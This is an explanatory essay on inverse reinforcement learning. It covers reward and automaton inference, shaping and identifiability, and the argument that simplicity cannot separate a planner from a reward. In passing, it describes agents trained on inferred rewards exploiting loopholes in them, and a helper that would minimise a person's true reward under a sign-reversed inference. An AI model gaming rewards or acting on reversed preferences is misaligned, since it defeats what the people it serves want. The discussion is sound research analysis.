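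One comparison method listed automata in order of size, and another ran DISS but chose at random where to leave the demonstration. Both needed more iterations than DISS to find good automata. Total running times were closer together in the first experiment, where DISS took 542 seconds, listing by size 617 and random choice 764. In the second, they took 353, 820 and 464 seconds respectively. Two experiments with one intended task on one grid show that the method can work, but give little evidence of how often it would.

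Other researchers use reward machines, which are automata that track progress through a task and output rewards. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, study what data are sufficient to learn a reward machine from states and a policy, without seeing the rewards or labels such as "water". *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a minimal reward machine is not necessarily optimal when an agent can't see the full state.

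Dividing a demonstration into pieces is another way to handle changes of goal. Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose replacing one complicated reward with several much simpler ones, each explaining part of the observations. A two-part code has to count the bits needed to describe the divisions, or there would be no reason to stop dividing. On the grid, the observer could make every next cell a new goal. Naming one of four neighbours takes 2 bits, so 14 such goals take 28 bits, and the list of goals just repeats the path.

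### How the choice of code decides the winner

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, calculated how well the parts of the water task explain six demonstrations, one of which failed because the robot kept slipping. They considered a prior essential to avoid overfitting but left open how to set it. A rough code for automata can provide one.

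Suppose the code lists each transition by its starting state, colour and final state, and that any colour not listed leaves the state unchanged. A colour takes 2 bits. A state takes 2 bits if the automaton has three or four states, and 1 bit if it has two. The table combines this code length with Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's likelihoods, converted to bits, for automata that stop at the charger.

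| Task | Bits saved on the demonstrations | Bits for the automaton | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything goes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −31.7 | 4 | −35.7 |
| Reach a charger | 7.2 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Reach a charger and avoid lava | 5.8 | 12 | −6.2 |
| Reach a charger, but not while wet | 21.6 | 24 | −2.4 |
| All three rules | 39.0 | 36 | 3.0 |

The full task predicts the demonstrations best by far, but in this code it scores about the same as "reach a charger". Under the grammar from 2017, where every candidate takes about 10 bits to describe, the full task would save a net 29 bits. If the automaton also has to check what the robot does after charging, it needs five states and eleven transitions. At 3 bits per state, this comes to 88 bits, and "reach a charger" scores much better. The behaviour and the planner are the same in all three cases.

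More data would reduce the influence of the code, because the number of bits needed to state a task stays fixed as the evidence grows. With twelve demonstrations like these six, the full task would save 78 bits and still take 36 bits to state in the first code, for a net saving of 42, while "reach a charger" would have a net saving of about 10.

"Avoid lava" is part of the real task, but it does much worse than "anything goes". This is probably because a robot rewarded only for avoiding lava would stay well away from it, whereas these robots had to go near it to reach the charger. An observer who tests one rule at a time could therefore reject a true one.

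The same experiment also shows that a task that takes longer to state can have a shorter policy. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia store each task's policy as a decision diagram, which merges decisions that lead to the same outcome. The diagram for "avoid lava" alone has 1,797 nodes, while the diagram for that rule plus two others has 577.

The results depend on the model of chance as well as on the code. In another test, the only demonstration showed a robot trying to reach a yellow tile while avoiding red ones, and failing because the wind pushed it off course. The 2017 model does not account for the robot's inability to foresee the wind. Under that model, the real task was less likely than "anything goes", whereas under the version with causal entropy it was more than three times as likely.

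The DISS code makes further assumptions. It describes an automaton by listing only the colours that change its internal state, so a task that ignores most colours has a short description. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also remove white tiles from the examples and merge repeated colours into one. This favours tasks that don't involve counting and makes a task such as "stay on the charger for three steps" impossible to learn.

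Some choices between automata depend on the code, however many demonstrations there are. If the grid contains no lava, an automaton that forbids lava predicts the same behaviour as one that doesn't mention it. The second part of the total is equal for both, so the simpler automaton is chosen whether or not the robot would avoid lava. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of demonstrations. Their automata differed from the intended task partly because the grid and the 15-step planning limit made some of the differences impossible to see.

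### Rewards written as programs

If a reward function is a computer program, its length is easy to measure. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2021), an engineer writes part of a reward program in a small special-purpose language, and an algorithm then uses demonstrations to find the most likely way to complete it. The engineer's part also describes the task, although it is written before the search begins.

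More recent methods use language models to write the program. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) infers rewards as Python code from demonstrations. It gives a language model states from expert and random behaviour, and the model writes several functions meant to assign high values to the expert's states and low values to the others. *GRACE* keeps the functions that do this best and has the model revise them using the states they get wrong. It can also train an agent on the best reward and add the agent's behaviour as new negative examples, which exposes loopholes in the reward.

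Sapora and colleagues justify the use of code with a version of the premise from Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, that reward functions are often far simpler to express than the policies that maximise them. They cite that paper, along with Stephen Cook's 1971 paper on theorem proving and a 1956 letter by Kurt Gödel. The latter two compare the time needed to find a proof with the time needed to check one. They support the claim that recognising success can take less computation than achieving it, but not the claim that reward functions often have shorter descriptions than policies.

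On BabyAI, a set of tasks in small grid worlds, rewards inferred from eight expert demonstrations per task perfectly separated expert states from random ones in new data. Agents trained on these rewards succeeded every time at "go to the red ball" and at opening two doors in order. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a neural network to recognise expert behaviour, succeeded 35% and 37% of the time at these tasks with 2,000 demonstrations each.

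However, the learner was told which moment counted as success, so the program only had to describe what success looks like. BabyAI ends an episode when the agent succeeds, and Sapora and colleagues therefore used only the last state of each expert demonstration as a positive example. Even so, on a new task that involved opening a matching door, agents trained on the inferred reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. The inferred reward may have been wrong in states that neither the expert nor the random agent had reached, or correct but hard to learn from.

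In simulated robot control, *GRACE* came close to the true reward on some tasks but did worse on a humanoid robot, averaging about 5,800 to 5,900, while adversarial imitation from 200 demonstrations scored about 6,500. Sapora and colleagues suggest that language models have trouble with the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's state.

*GRACE* maximises a score that doesn't include program length. A program could simply copy the training demonstrations, by listing their final states and giving a high value only to those, and it would get a perfect score on the training data. Language models don't usually write such programs when asked for a reward function, and tests on new data would expose one, but the search itself wouldn't reject it.

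The preference for sensible programs therefore comes from the language model. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text, so it defines a code in which likely programs have short codewords. A 300-character function takes 2,400 bits at 8 bits per character, but may take far fewer in this code, because much of Python is predictable. Decoding the function requires the language model, including its billions of parameters and everything it has learned about doors, keys and balls.

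A learner can also build a code from experience. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses earlier tasks to learn which rewards to expect, so that a few demonstrations can be enough for a new task. *GRACE* does something similar within its search when it infers a reward for many tasks at once. It writes many new functions at first, but after about ten rounds it mostly reuses existing ones, such as one that finds the agent's position. A shared function adds its full length to the description only once, and each later task adds only the length of a call to it.

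Other recent systems don't rely on behaviour alone to write reward programs. *PROF* (2025) learns from recorded demonstrations, but first asks a language model for candidate rewards based on a description of the environment, then ranks and refines them. *InterEvolve* (2026) evolves reward programs for humanoid robots that move objects. Its programs divide a task into stages, much like the states of an automaton, each with its own reward code, completion condition and optional memory. The system judges every edit by what the robot does when it runs the program, so an extra stage has to improve the motion, but the improvement doesn't have to outweigh the bits the stage adds to the program's length.

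## Whether a recovered reward transfers to a new environment

The claim that rewards transfer is the claim about length again, spread over many environments. Suppose that a robot has to reach the charger in the top right corner of N different 8 by 8 mazes. Each maze needs its own policy table of 126 bits, so the tables take 126N bits in total. The reward still takes 6 bits, because the charger is always in the same cell. For a hundred mazes, that is 12,600 bits against 6. If the reader gets the maps anyway but has no planner, an 8,000-bit planner has to be sent only once, and the planner and reward together are shorter than the tables from the 64th maze on. (Extra mazes don't show which planner the robot itself uses, since a different planner with a different reward could produce the same routes in all of them.)

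The policy-copying reward does not transfer to a new maze. A reward copied from the first maze's policy rewards the robot for walking into the second maze's walls, so it has to be rewritten for every maze, at 126 bits each time. The zero reward is not ruled out, because it is equally short in every maze and makes every policy optimal in all of them.

However, comparing rewards only with policies stored as tables understates how well policies can transfer. A policy can also transfer if it refers to what the robot meets on the way rather than to numbered cells. For example, "Keep your left hand on the wall" is a short policy that reaches a charger in the corner of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer edge, though not always by the shortest route.

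Within one environment, a reward is not automatically better than a policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies a learner that fits a reward with d weights to n demonstrations. If transitions are deterministic and some such reward produces the expert's behaviour, the mismatch between the learner's paths and the expert's shrinks in proportion to d/n. Copying the expert's actions with a suitable d-weight policy gives the same rate. Computation aside, the better choice is whichever can describe the expert with fewer weights. The general case for rewards therefore depends heavily on what happens when the environment changes.

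Economists have a classic argument that copying behaviour fails when the environment changes. Robert Lucas observed in 1976 that people's decision rules change systematically when their circumstances do, so a model fitted to the old rules will mispredict the response to a new government policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), cite his critique as a reason to look for the reward that people actually face, rather than any reward that fits their behaviour. They then work out how far that reward can be identified from behaviour.

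### Potential shaping

Some differences between rewards make no difference to behaviour in any environment. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999 for potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and replace the reward R for a step from s to s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms have a discounted total of

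[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

because everything after the first Φ(s₀) cancels with a neighbour. The robot can't change the state it starts in, so every policy's value changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The proof doesn't mention the dynamics, so it holds in every environment.

It holds, that is, as long as the added term refers to the state the robot actually reaches. Many methods infer a reward that depends only on the state and action. In that form, the shaped reward contains an average over next states:

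R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

This expression has the dynamics P of the old environment built into it. If the robot moves to an environment with dynamics P′, the old average stays in the reward table and the terms no longer cancel. Apart from shaping that is harmless in the new environment, the table then contains an error of

γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P′(s′ | s, a)] Φ(s′)

for each state and action.

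### What one environment leaves open

In the maximum-entropy model, shaping is the only ambiguity that remains when an observer knows the whole policy, the dynamics and the discount factor. The soft Bellman equations can be rearranged to give the reward:

R(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except V, the soft value of each state. Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy, and V = 0 gives the log-policy reward. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with the same result for economic models in 2002.

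The theorem means that behaviour shows which actions the robot prefers in each state, but not how much of that preference comes from immediate reward and how much from the state the action leads to.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the theorem to infinite sets of states and actions and add a second gap. With a fixed starting distribution, the reward can also change in any way in states the robot has no chance of visiting. A maximum-entropy robot eventually tries every action, so no behaviour could reach these states. An example is a room behind a locked door. If someone unlocks the door for the next robot, the first robot's behaviour can't show whether the room is good or bad.

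The two-room corridor shows how shaping can change what a reward predicts in a new environment. The first reward that fits the robot there gives 1 for being in room 2, and the second gives 0.9 for choosing "right". Shaping the first with Φ = 0 in room 1 and Φ = 1 in room 2 produces the second. If an electrician crosses this robot's wires too, the first reward predicts that it will choose "left" 71% of the time, while the second still predicts "right" 71% of the time.

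A much smaller change can do more damage. Shaping with Φ = −1,000 in room 2 turns the first reward into this table:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 0 | −900 |
| Room 2 | 1,001 | 101 |

This table also predicts that the robot goes right 71% of the time. Now suppose that one "right" in a hundred fails and leads to room 1. By the formula above, the error in the reward for "right" is 0.9 × 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9. The table now predicts that the robot chooses "right" about once in 3,300 moves, while the original reward still predicts 71%. Φ can be as large as we like, so it can magnify the effect of any change in the dynamics. A learned reward may therefore fail to transfer even between nearly identical environments.

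### The shortest reward can be the wrong one

Preferring short descriptions would rule out that table, because its large numbers take more bits, but the shortest reward in the class isn't necessarily the one that transfers.

Suppose a warehouse has 64 bays, and 32 of them, scattered without pattern, have chargers. A robot has two buttons. The red button takes it to a random bay with a charger, and the green button takes it to a random bay without one. Its true reward is 1 for being in a bay with a charger, and specifying which bays have chargers takes about 61 bits.

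Shaping this reward with Φ equal to the reward itself cancels the term for the current bay. The remaining reward is 0.9 times the chance that the next bay has a charger, which is 0.9 for pressing red and 0 for pressing green. Naming the button takes one bit, and the resulting reward predicts the same behaviour as the original. A two-part code is therefore 60 bits shorter when it names the button than when it describes the chargers, no matter how long the observer watches.

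If an electrician swaps the two buttons, the short reward sends the robot to the empty bays. Similarly, a code that can refer to the dynamics can describe the chargers in a few bits as "wherever the red button leads", but after the swap this phrase refers to the empty bays.

Seeing many environments eventually helps, because an observer who keeps the button reward must add one bit for each wiring to specify the right button. The list of chargers becomes the shorter description only after about 60 wirings. Until then, the button reward is the shorter description of everything the observer has seen, but it may fail in the next warehouse.

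### What a second environment adds

An observer who doesn't rely on length can often do with two environments. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors. Each environment leaves its own value function unknown, but the reward has to fit both. They prove that the reward is then fixed up to a constant if the equations

w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′), for every s and a,

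have no solution in which w and w̃ both vary from state to state. The tilde marks the second environment. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| equations and only 2|S| unknowns, so the condition holds if the actions have varied enough effects.

Crossing the wires in the two-room corridor meets this condition, and so does leaving the wires alone and watching a second, less patient robot with γ = 0.5. If both robots are rewarded for being in room 2, the second robot goes right only 62% of the time, but if both are rewarded for choosing "right", it still does so 71% of the time.

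A known deadline can also settle the question, provided the reward doesn't change over time. Cao and colleagues give general conditions for this, extending a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues for deterministic dynamics. In the corridor, watching the last step is enough. A robot rewarded for its present room gains nothing from its final move and chooses at random, while one rewarded for choosing "right" still does so 71% of the time.

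Even when the environments provide enough information in principle, recovering the reward may take a lot of data. If the second corridor differs only in that "right" fails once in a hundred moves, it meets the condition, but the two rewards predict 70.9% and 71.1%. Telling these apart with reasonable confidence takes around 240,000 recorded moves, whereas a handful would be enough with crossed wires. Cao and colleagues warn that the recovered reward is unstable when the equations are close to having an extra solution.

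Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantees for recovering reward weights may also fail to carry over to a new environment. Their 2024 results assumed that the demonstrations covered all the states. Their 2026 results drop this assumption but measure error by its effect on behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations took place. The estimate of a weight that hardly mattered there can be far off and still count as nearly right, but that weight may be decisive in a new environment.

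Predicting behaviour after a change doesn't always require knowing the true reward. If two rewards differ only by shaping, adding the same known amount to both leaves that difference unchanged, so they still predict the same behaviour as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. A forecast of how drivers will respond to a tax can therefore be right even if the forecaster's reward differs from the true one by shaping, provided the tax only changes what each choice costs.

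In the lecture note, Kang calls the economists' anchor-action assumption a normalisation and not a restriction. That is right for the original environment and for forecasts like the one about the tax, but once the dynamics change, the assumption becomes a claim about what the agent wants. In the two-room corridor, anchoring "left" at zero selects the reward function that rewards choosing "right", which fails when the wires are crossed.

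### Learning from a series of tasks

A learner that can choose the environments can find the reward quickly. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person who has the same private reward θ in every task, such as a reward for courtesy towards other drivers. Each task adds its own known reward, such as one for parking successfully. The private reward depends only on the state, and the person always acts optimally for the sum of the private and task rewards.

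Amin and colleagues show that two private rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in all possible tasks only if they differ by a constant. Fixing the reward of one reference state at 0 removes the constant, so any remaining difference in the private reward θ changes the optimal behaviour in some task.

Their learner puts the person in an artificial environment where every state offers two actions: stay forever, or move to the reference state and remain there. The learner adds a known bonus b(s) to each state. If the person stays, θ(s) + b(s) is at least 0, and if the person leaves, it is at most 0. Choosing each new bonus to test the midpoint of the remaining range for θ(s) halves the uncertainty about every state at once. If each θ(s) lies between −1 and 1, seven such demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states. Because the size of the bonus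 is known, the learner also recovers the scale of the reward, which normally can't be determined from an exactly optimal person's demonstrations.

Few people would agree to live in such an environment, so Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that the learner doesn't choose. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than ε. The algorithm keeps a region of rewards that are still possible and plans with the reward at its centre. Each correction cuts the region through the centre, so the number of mistakes is at most

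2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε),

where d is the number of unknown rewards. For the 63 unknown rewards on the 8 by 8 grid and ε = 0.1, this is about 46,000 mistakes. They also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

The mistake bound holds even if the learner never finds the person's reward. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, while most of θ remains unknown. The learner needs to know only as much about the reward as new tasks require.

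Other agents can also make a fixed environment uninformative about the reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. Suppose a ranger patrols the north of a park on half of all days, at random, and a poacher always gets a reward of 1 in the south. In the north, one poacher gets 2 on an unpatrolled day and 0 on a patrolled day, while another gets 10 and −8. Both average 1 in the north, so in the maximum-entropy model both go there half the time. If the ranger starts to patrol the north three days in four, the first poacher still goes there 38% of the time, but the second only 1%.

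Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, if the leader keeps its policy fixed, no algorithm can guarantee with probability above one half that the leader's loss will be smaller than some fixed amount, even with unlimited observations. They also note, following Rolland and colleagues (2022) and others, that a fixed policy can determine d reward weights only if a certain matrix of feature differences has rank d, which requires the follower to have more than d actions. In their method, the leader varies its policy in order to learn, and its loss after K rounds is at most of order d/√K, up to logarithmic factors. They show that no method can improve on the dependence on K.

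### Rewards that depend only on the state

When only one environment is available, the observer can restrict the kind of reward instead. The rule that rewards depend only on the state removes "0.9 for choosing 'right'" from the corridor at once. Fu, Luo and Levine built this rule into adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in 2017. Their classifier scores each step with

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

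in the hope that g will become the true reward and h will absorb the shaping. Kang sets out when this works. The true reward must depend only on the state, the dynamics must be deterministic, and training must reach an exact equilibrium, where the classifier can no longer distinguish the expert from the learner. The last condition concerns the layout of the environment. Draw a link between two states whenever the robot could reach either of them in one step from the same place. The links must connect all the states, and every state must be reachable in one step from somewhere. Then g equals the true reward up to a constant.

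The condition fails, for example, when a robot on a chessboard has to move to a neighbouring square at every step, because the links never join a black square to a white one. The robot alternates between black and white whatever it does, so a bonus for black squares can't affect its choices, and no observer can detect one. If the same robot moves to a board where it can stand still, a learner that wrongly inferred the bonus will have it wait on black squares. On our 8 by 8 grid, the robot can stay put by pushing against the edge, which is enough to connect the colours.

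Random dynamics bring back the ambiguity even for state rewards. In the warehouse, a robot that gets 1 in each of the 32 bays with chargers behaves exactly like a robot that gets 32 in one of those bays and nothing in the rest, because pressing the red button brings 1 on average either way. The second reward is also shorter. It takes 11 bits instead of 61, with 6 to name the bay and 5 to choose the amount from a list of 32. Kang's condition for random dynamics rules out such cases by requiring that only constant functions of the state have the same expected value at the next step under every action.

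Restricting the reward to states assumes that the agent's reward depends only on states, and a learner can't check this from behaviour in one environment if some state reward fits that behaviour. If a robot presses the red button because its maker rewarded it for pressing, this learner would infer that the robot values chargers.

### The deleted charging tile

State rewards can fail for reasons other than shaping. In the opening example of their 2017 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the water and drying tiles from their coloured grid, leaving only the rules about lava and charging. From demonstrations of this task, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning inferred a reward based on the colour of the tile and whether the robot was wet. A planner that maximised this reward with a discount factor of 0.69 avoided the lava and reached a charger. When they deleted the charging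 tile in the top left corner, the best path under the same reward and discount factor led through the lava, although a safe path to another charger still existed.

Some made-up distances show how this can happen. Suppose that a robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends on a charger and −1 for touching lava. If the nearest charger is removed, the robot can reach another in 4 steps through lava or in 10 steps around it. At a discount factor of 0.69, arriving in 4 steps rather than 10 adds about 0.65 to the discounted return, and touching lava on the second step subtracts about 0.48, so the robot goes through the lava. The penalty would have to exceed 1.37 to keep it out. When the first charger was close, a much smaller penalty was enough to produce safe behaviour, so the demonstrations contained little information about how bad lava is.

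Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues chose this single grid to illustrate a problem, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. The planner also changed in the example, because the learner assumed a partly random agent but an exact optimiser then used the reward. They point out that a different discount factor would keep the agent out of the lava, but someone would have to notice the problem and choose a new value. If the task is a set of acceptable paths, as in their method, a path through lava counts as a failure however far away the charger is.

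### Averaging over the rewards that remain

If the observer has no second environment and no reason to restrict the reward, several rewards will fit the observed behaviour and may recommend different actions in the new environment. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) compare three ways to choose a policy in this case. The first is to pick any reward that fits and hope it is the right one. They call this optimistic, and earlier experiments found that it often fails to generalise. The second is to choose the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest, but this can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. The third, which they prefer, is to choose the policy with the smallest average loss over the rewards that fit.

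Ramachandran and Amir had shown that the optimal policy for the average reward achieves this, so the learner only has to plan once. Lazzati and Metelli call the average reward the centroid and derive a formula for it.

The result depends on how the learner weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that even giving equal weight to all reward tables with entries between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen the expert. They choose weights that make every deterministic policy equally likely in advance. Every policy on the 8 by 8 grid then gets a codeword of 126 bits, so going straight to the charger is no simpler than following random arrows. These weights are reasonable for a learner that knows nothing about the expert, but they drop the assumption that real tasks have short rewards.

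Averaging the two rewards also can't supply the missing information. In the two-room corridor, the average is 0.5 for being in room 2 plus 0.45 for choosing "right". After the electrician crosses the wires, the two terms cancel exactly, so a planner using the average reward is indifferent between the actions in both rooms.

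## Whether simplicity can separate a goal from the way it is pursued

Every method so far has assumed a fixed planner, either an exact maximiser or one with a particular kind of noise. People fit neither description well. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects to finish in two weeks, and still misses it. The student misjudged how long the work would take, but an observer who assumes a rational planner has to explain the missed deadline through the reward, and may conclude that the student enjoys losing sleep over a paper that arrives too late.

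The observer could try to infer the planner along with the reward, but many combinations of the two will fit the observed behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring the shortest combination, as the two-part code does for rewards alone, doesn't work.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a planner p takes any reward function R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The planner covers everything that affects how a person acts on their reward function, including skill, ignorance and bias. The model also assumes that the observer knows everything about the environment and what the person would do in every state. The observer can therefore predict every action, and only has to work out how to divide the policy into a planner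 and a reward.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward, some planner turns that reward into π. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. Behaviour also rules out very few planners, because any planner that can produce π does so for some reward.

Suppose there are three candidate rewards in the two-room corridor: 1 in room 1, 1 in room 2, or zero everywhere. There are four deterministic policies, and a planner assigns one of them to each reward, which gives 4³ = 64 planners and 192 planner-reward pairs. Seeing that the robot always goes right rules out 144 of these pairs. The remaining 48 include 16 for each reward, so an observer who started with all pairs equally likely has learned something about the combination of planner and reward, but nothing about the reward itself.

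This is a problem for anyone who wants to act on the inferred reward, such as the designer of a machine that helps people. A policy's regret is the value of the best possible policy minus the policy's own value. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward. Since every reward is still possible, the machine can't rule out that reward.

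The bound follows from comparing a reward with its negative. Suppose the helper controls a robot that starts in room 1, and the reward is 1 in room 2 and −1 in room 1. With γ = 0.9, the best policy has value 8 and the worst −10. If the helper's policy has value v under this reward, its regret is 8 − v. If the true reward is the negative of this one, the same policy's regret is v + 10. The two regrets add up to 18, so at least one is 9 or more. The general proof applies the same comparison to the reward with the largest gap between its best and worst policies. The bound concerns only the worst case, whose probability depends on how the observer weights the pairs.

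### Three degenerate pairs

Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems, and a preference for simple hypotheses usually gets round them. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure each pair by K(p, R), the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward. They find three useless pairs that are very short:

- The indifferent pair combines the zero reward with a planner that returns π whatever the reward.
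- The greedy pair combines the policy-copying reward with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The anti-greedy pair combines the negative of the policy-copying reward with a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three are compatible with π. The argument that they are short has three steps.

1. Any compatible pair gives the policy after one simple operation, which is to run p on R. So K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁.
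2. A program for the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent pair, the instructions amount to "ignore the reward and do this". So K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c₂.
3. Together, these give K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂ for every compatible pair, including the shortest.

No compatible pair, however sensible, can therefore be shorter than the degenerate ones by more than a constant.

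The constants depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if operations like these add at most a small number of bits, c, to a description, and they count a pair as among the shortest if its description is within c bits of the minimum length. The proof follows almost immediately from these definitions, so the result depends mainly on whether ordinary languages are reasonable in this sense. They probably are, since finding the action with the highest reward takes only a loop and a comparison. But one could design a language in which the sensible pair has the codeword 0 and all the other pairs have extremely long codewords.

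### Reversing both halves

It is also hard to use simplicity to distinguish a reward R from its negative, −R. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward and then plans as p does, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If p maximises reward, −p minimises it. Applying −p to −R gives the same behaviour as applying p to R, because the two minus signs cancel. A robot that heads for the charger could therefore be maximising a reward for reaching it or minimising a reward for avoiding it.

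This reversed pair is the most dangerous of the wrong answers, because a helper that maximises −R minimises the person's real reward. A helper acting on the zero reward has no preferences, and one acting on the policy-copying reward repeats what the person does.

In the maze example from the previous section, the robot takes a shortest route to the charger in each maze, and the reader has the maps. A policy table takes 126 bits per maze, a route planner 8,000 bits and the reward 6 bits. Suppose the extra instructions take 50 bits for the indifferent pair, 100 for the greedy pair, 120 for the anti-greedy pair and 20 for the reversal.

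| Pair | One maze | A hundred mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Route planner, reward for the charger | 8,006 | 8,006 |
| The same pair reversed | 8,026 | 8,026 |
| Indifferent | 176 | 8,056 |
| Greedy | 226 | 8,106 |
| Anti-greedy | 246 | 8,126 |

With one maze, the table is a much shorter program for the robot's behaviour than the route planner, and the degenerate pairs can use it, so they are much shorter than the sensible pair. With a hundred mazes, the tables would take 12,600 bits. If running the planner on the reward is now the shortest way to produce the routes, the degenerate pairs have to contain that program plus extra instructions, which makes them slightly longer than the sensible pair. The theorem is consistent with both columns, because it only guarantees that the degenerate pairs are never much longer than the shortest pair.

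If each pair has probability 2^(−length), a lead of 20 bits makes the sensible pair about a million times as probable as the reversed pair. But which pair is shorter depends on a convention. Control engineers often describe a task by a cost function to minimise. In a language whose built-in planner minimises, the sensible pair needs the extra minus sign in its planner, and similar odds could favour the reversed pair.

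Measuring simplicity differently doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count running time, such as Levin's. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself, so under these measures it is still about as simple as the policy. A greedy planner that checks the copying reward for every action is slower, but one that can read the reward's source code can recognise the copying reward and run the policy just once.

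Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward fails too, because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally long would exclude all three pairs but still allow a mixture, such as the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the others.

### Why more environments don't help

In the previous section, observers resolved several ambiguities by changing the environment, but they always knew the planner. If they don't know the planner, adding environments only makes the policy larger. An observer can treat a hundred mazes as one environment whose state includes which maze the robot is in. The robot's behaviour across all of them is then a single policy, so the theorem still applies. The reversed pair predicts the same action as the original in every maze, including mazes not yet built.

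As the table shows, adding environments can still change which pair is shortest, by making it worthwhile to include a planner. But in any environment, an observation that fits the sensible pair also fits its reversal.

Asking people what they want doesn't solve this problem either. Saying "I wish I had gone running" is one more action, and the indifferent planner produces it along with all the others. The statement is evidence about the reward only if the observer assumes that people usually mean what they say.

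*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two researchers, compares the situation with two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data will change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter in practice because either theory can be used for prediction. With preferences, the choice between R and −R does matter, because a helper that acts on the reward would do opposite things under each, even though both predict the person equally well.

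### Is the sensible pair really longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate and reversed pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair, which agrees with human judgements about rationality, is not close to the minimum length. A proof would need a formal definition of such a pair, and they point out that this definition would probably solve the original problem. Instead, they give three mostly qualitative arguments.

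The first argument is that human biases take a lot of information to describe. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to imply the size of such effects for every decision, but the degenerate pairs contain no such detail. In the indifferent and greedy pairs, the person never makes a mistake, and in the anti-greedy pair, the person loses exactly 1 at every step.

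Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that judgements of rationality vary too much to follow from behaviour alone. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Any particular division into planner and reward therefore contains information about whoever made it. They add that people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour.

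These arguments are weaker than they look. A sensible pair is certainly long, but so is any program that reproduces everything a person would do. What matters is the difference between the two. Because the pair determines the policy, a standard identity gives

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*)

up to a constant, where π* is the shortest program for the policy. The last term is the number of bits it takes to specify the sensible pair for a reader who already has that program. The conjecture amounts to the claim that this number is large.

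In the hundred mazes the number is tiny, because the shortest program already consists of a planner and a reward, and the only extra information needed is where one ends and the other begins. The pair also determines things that the list of routes doesn't, such as how much the robot loses by taking a wrong turn. A pair can therefore contain information that the behaviour doesn't without being much longer.

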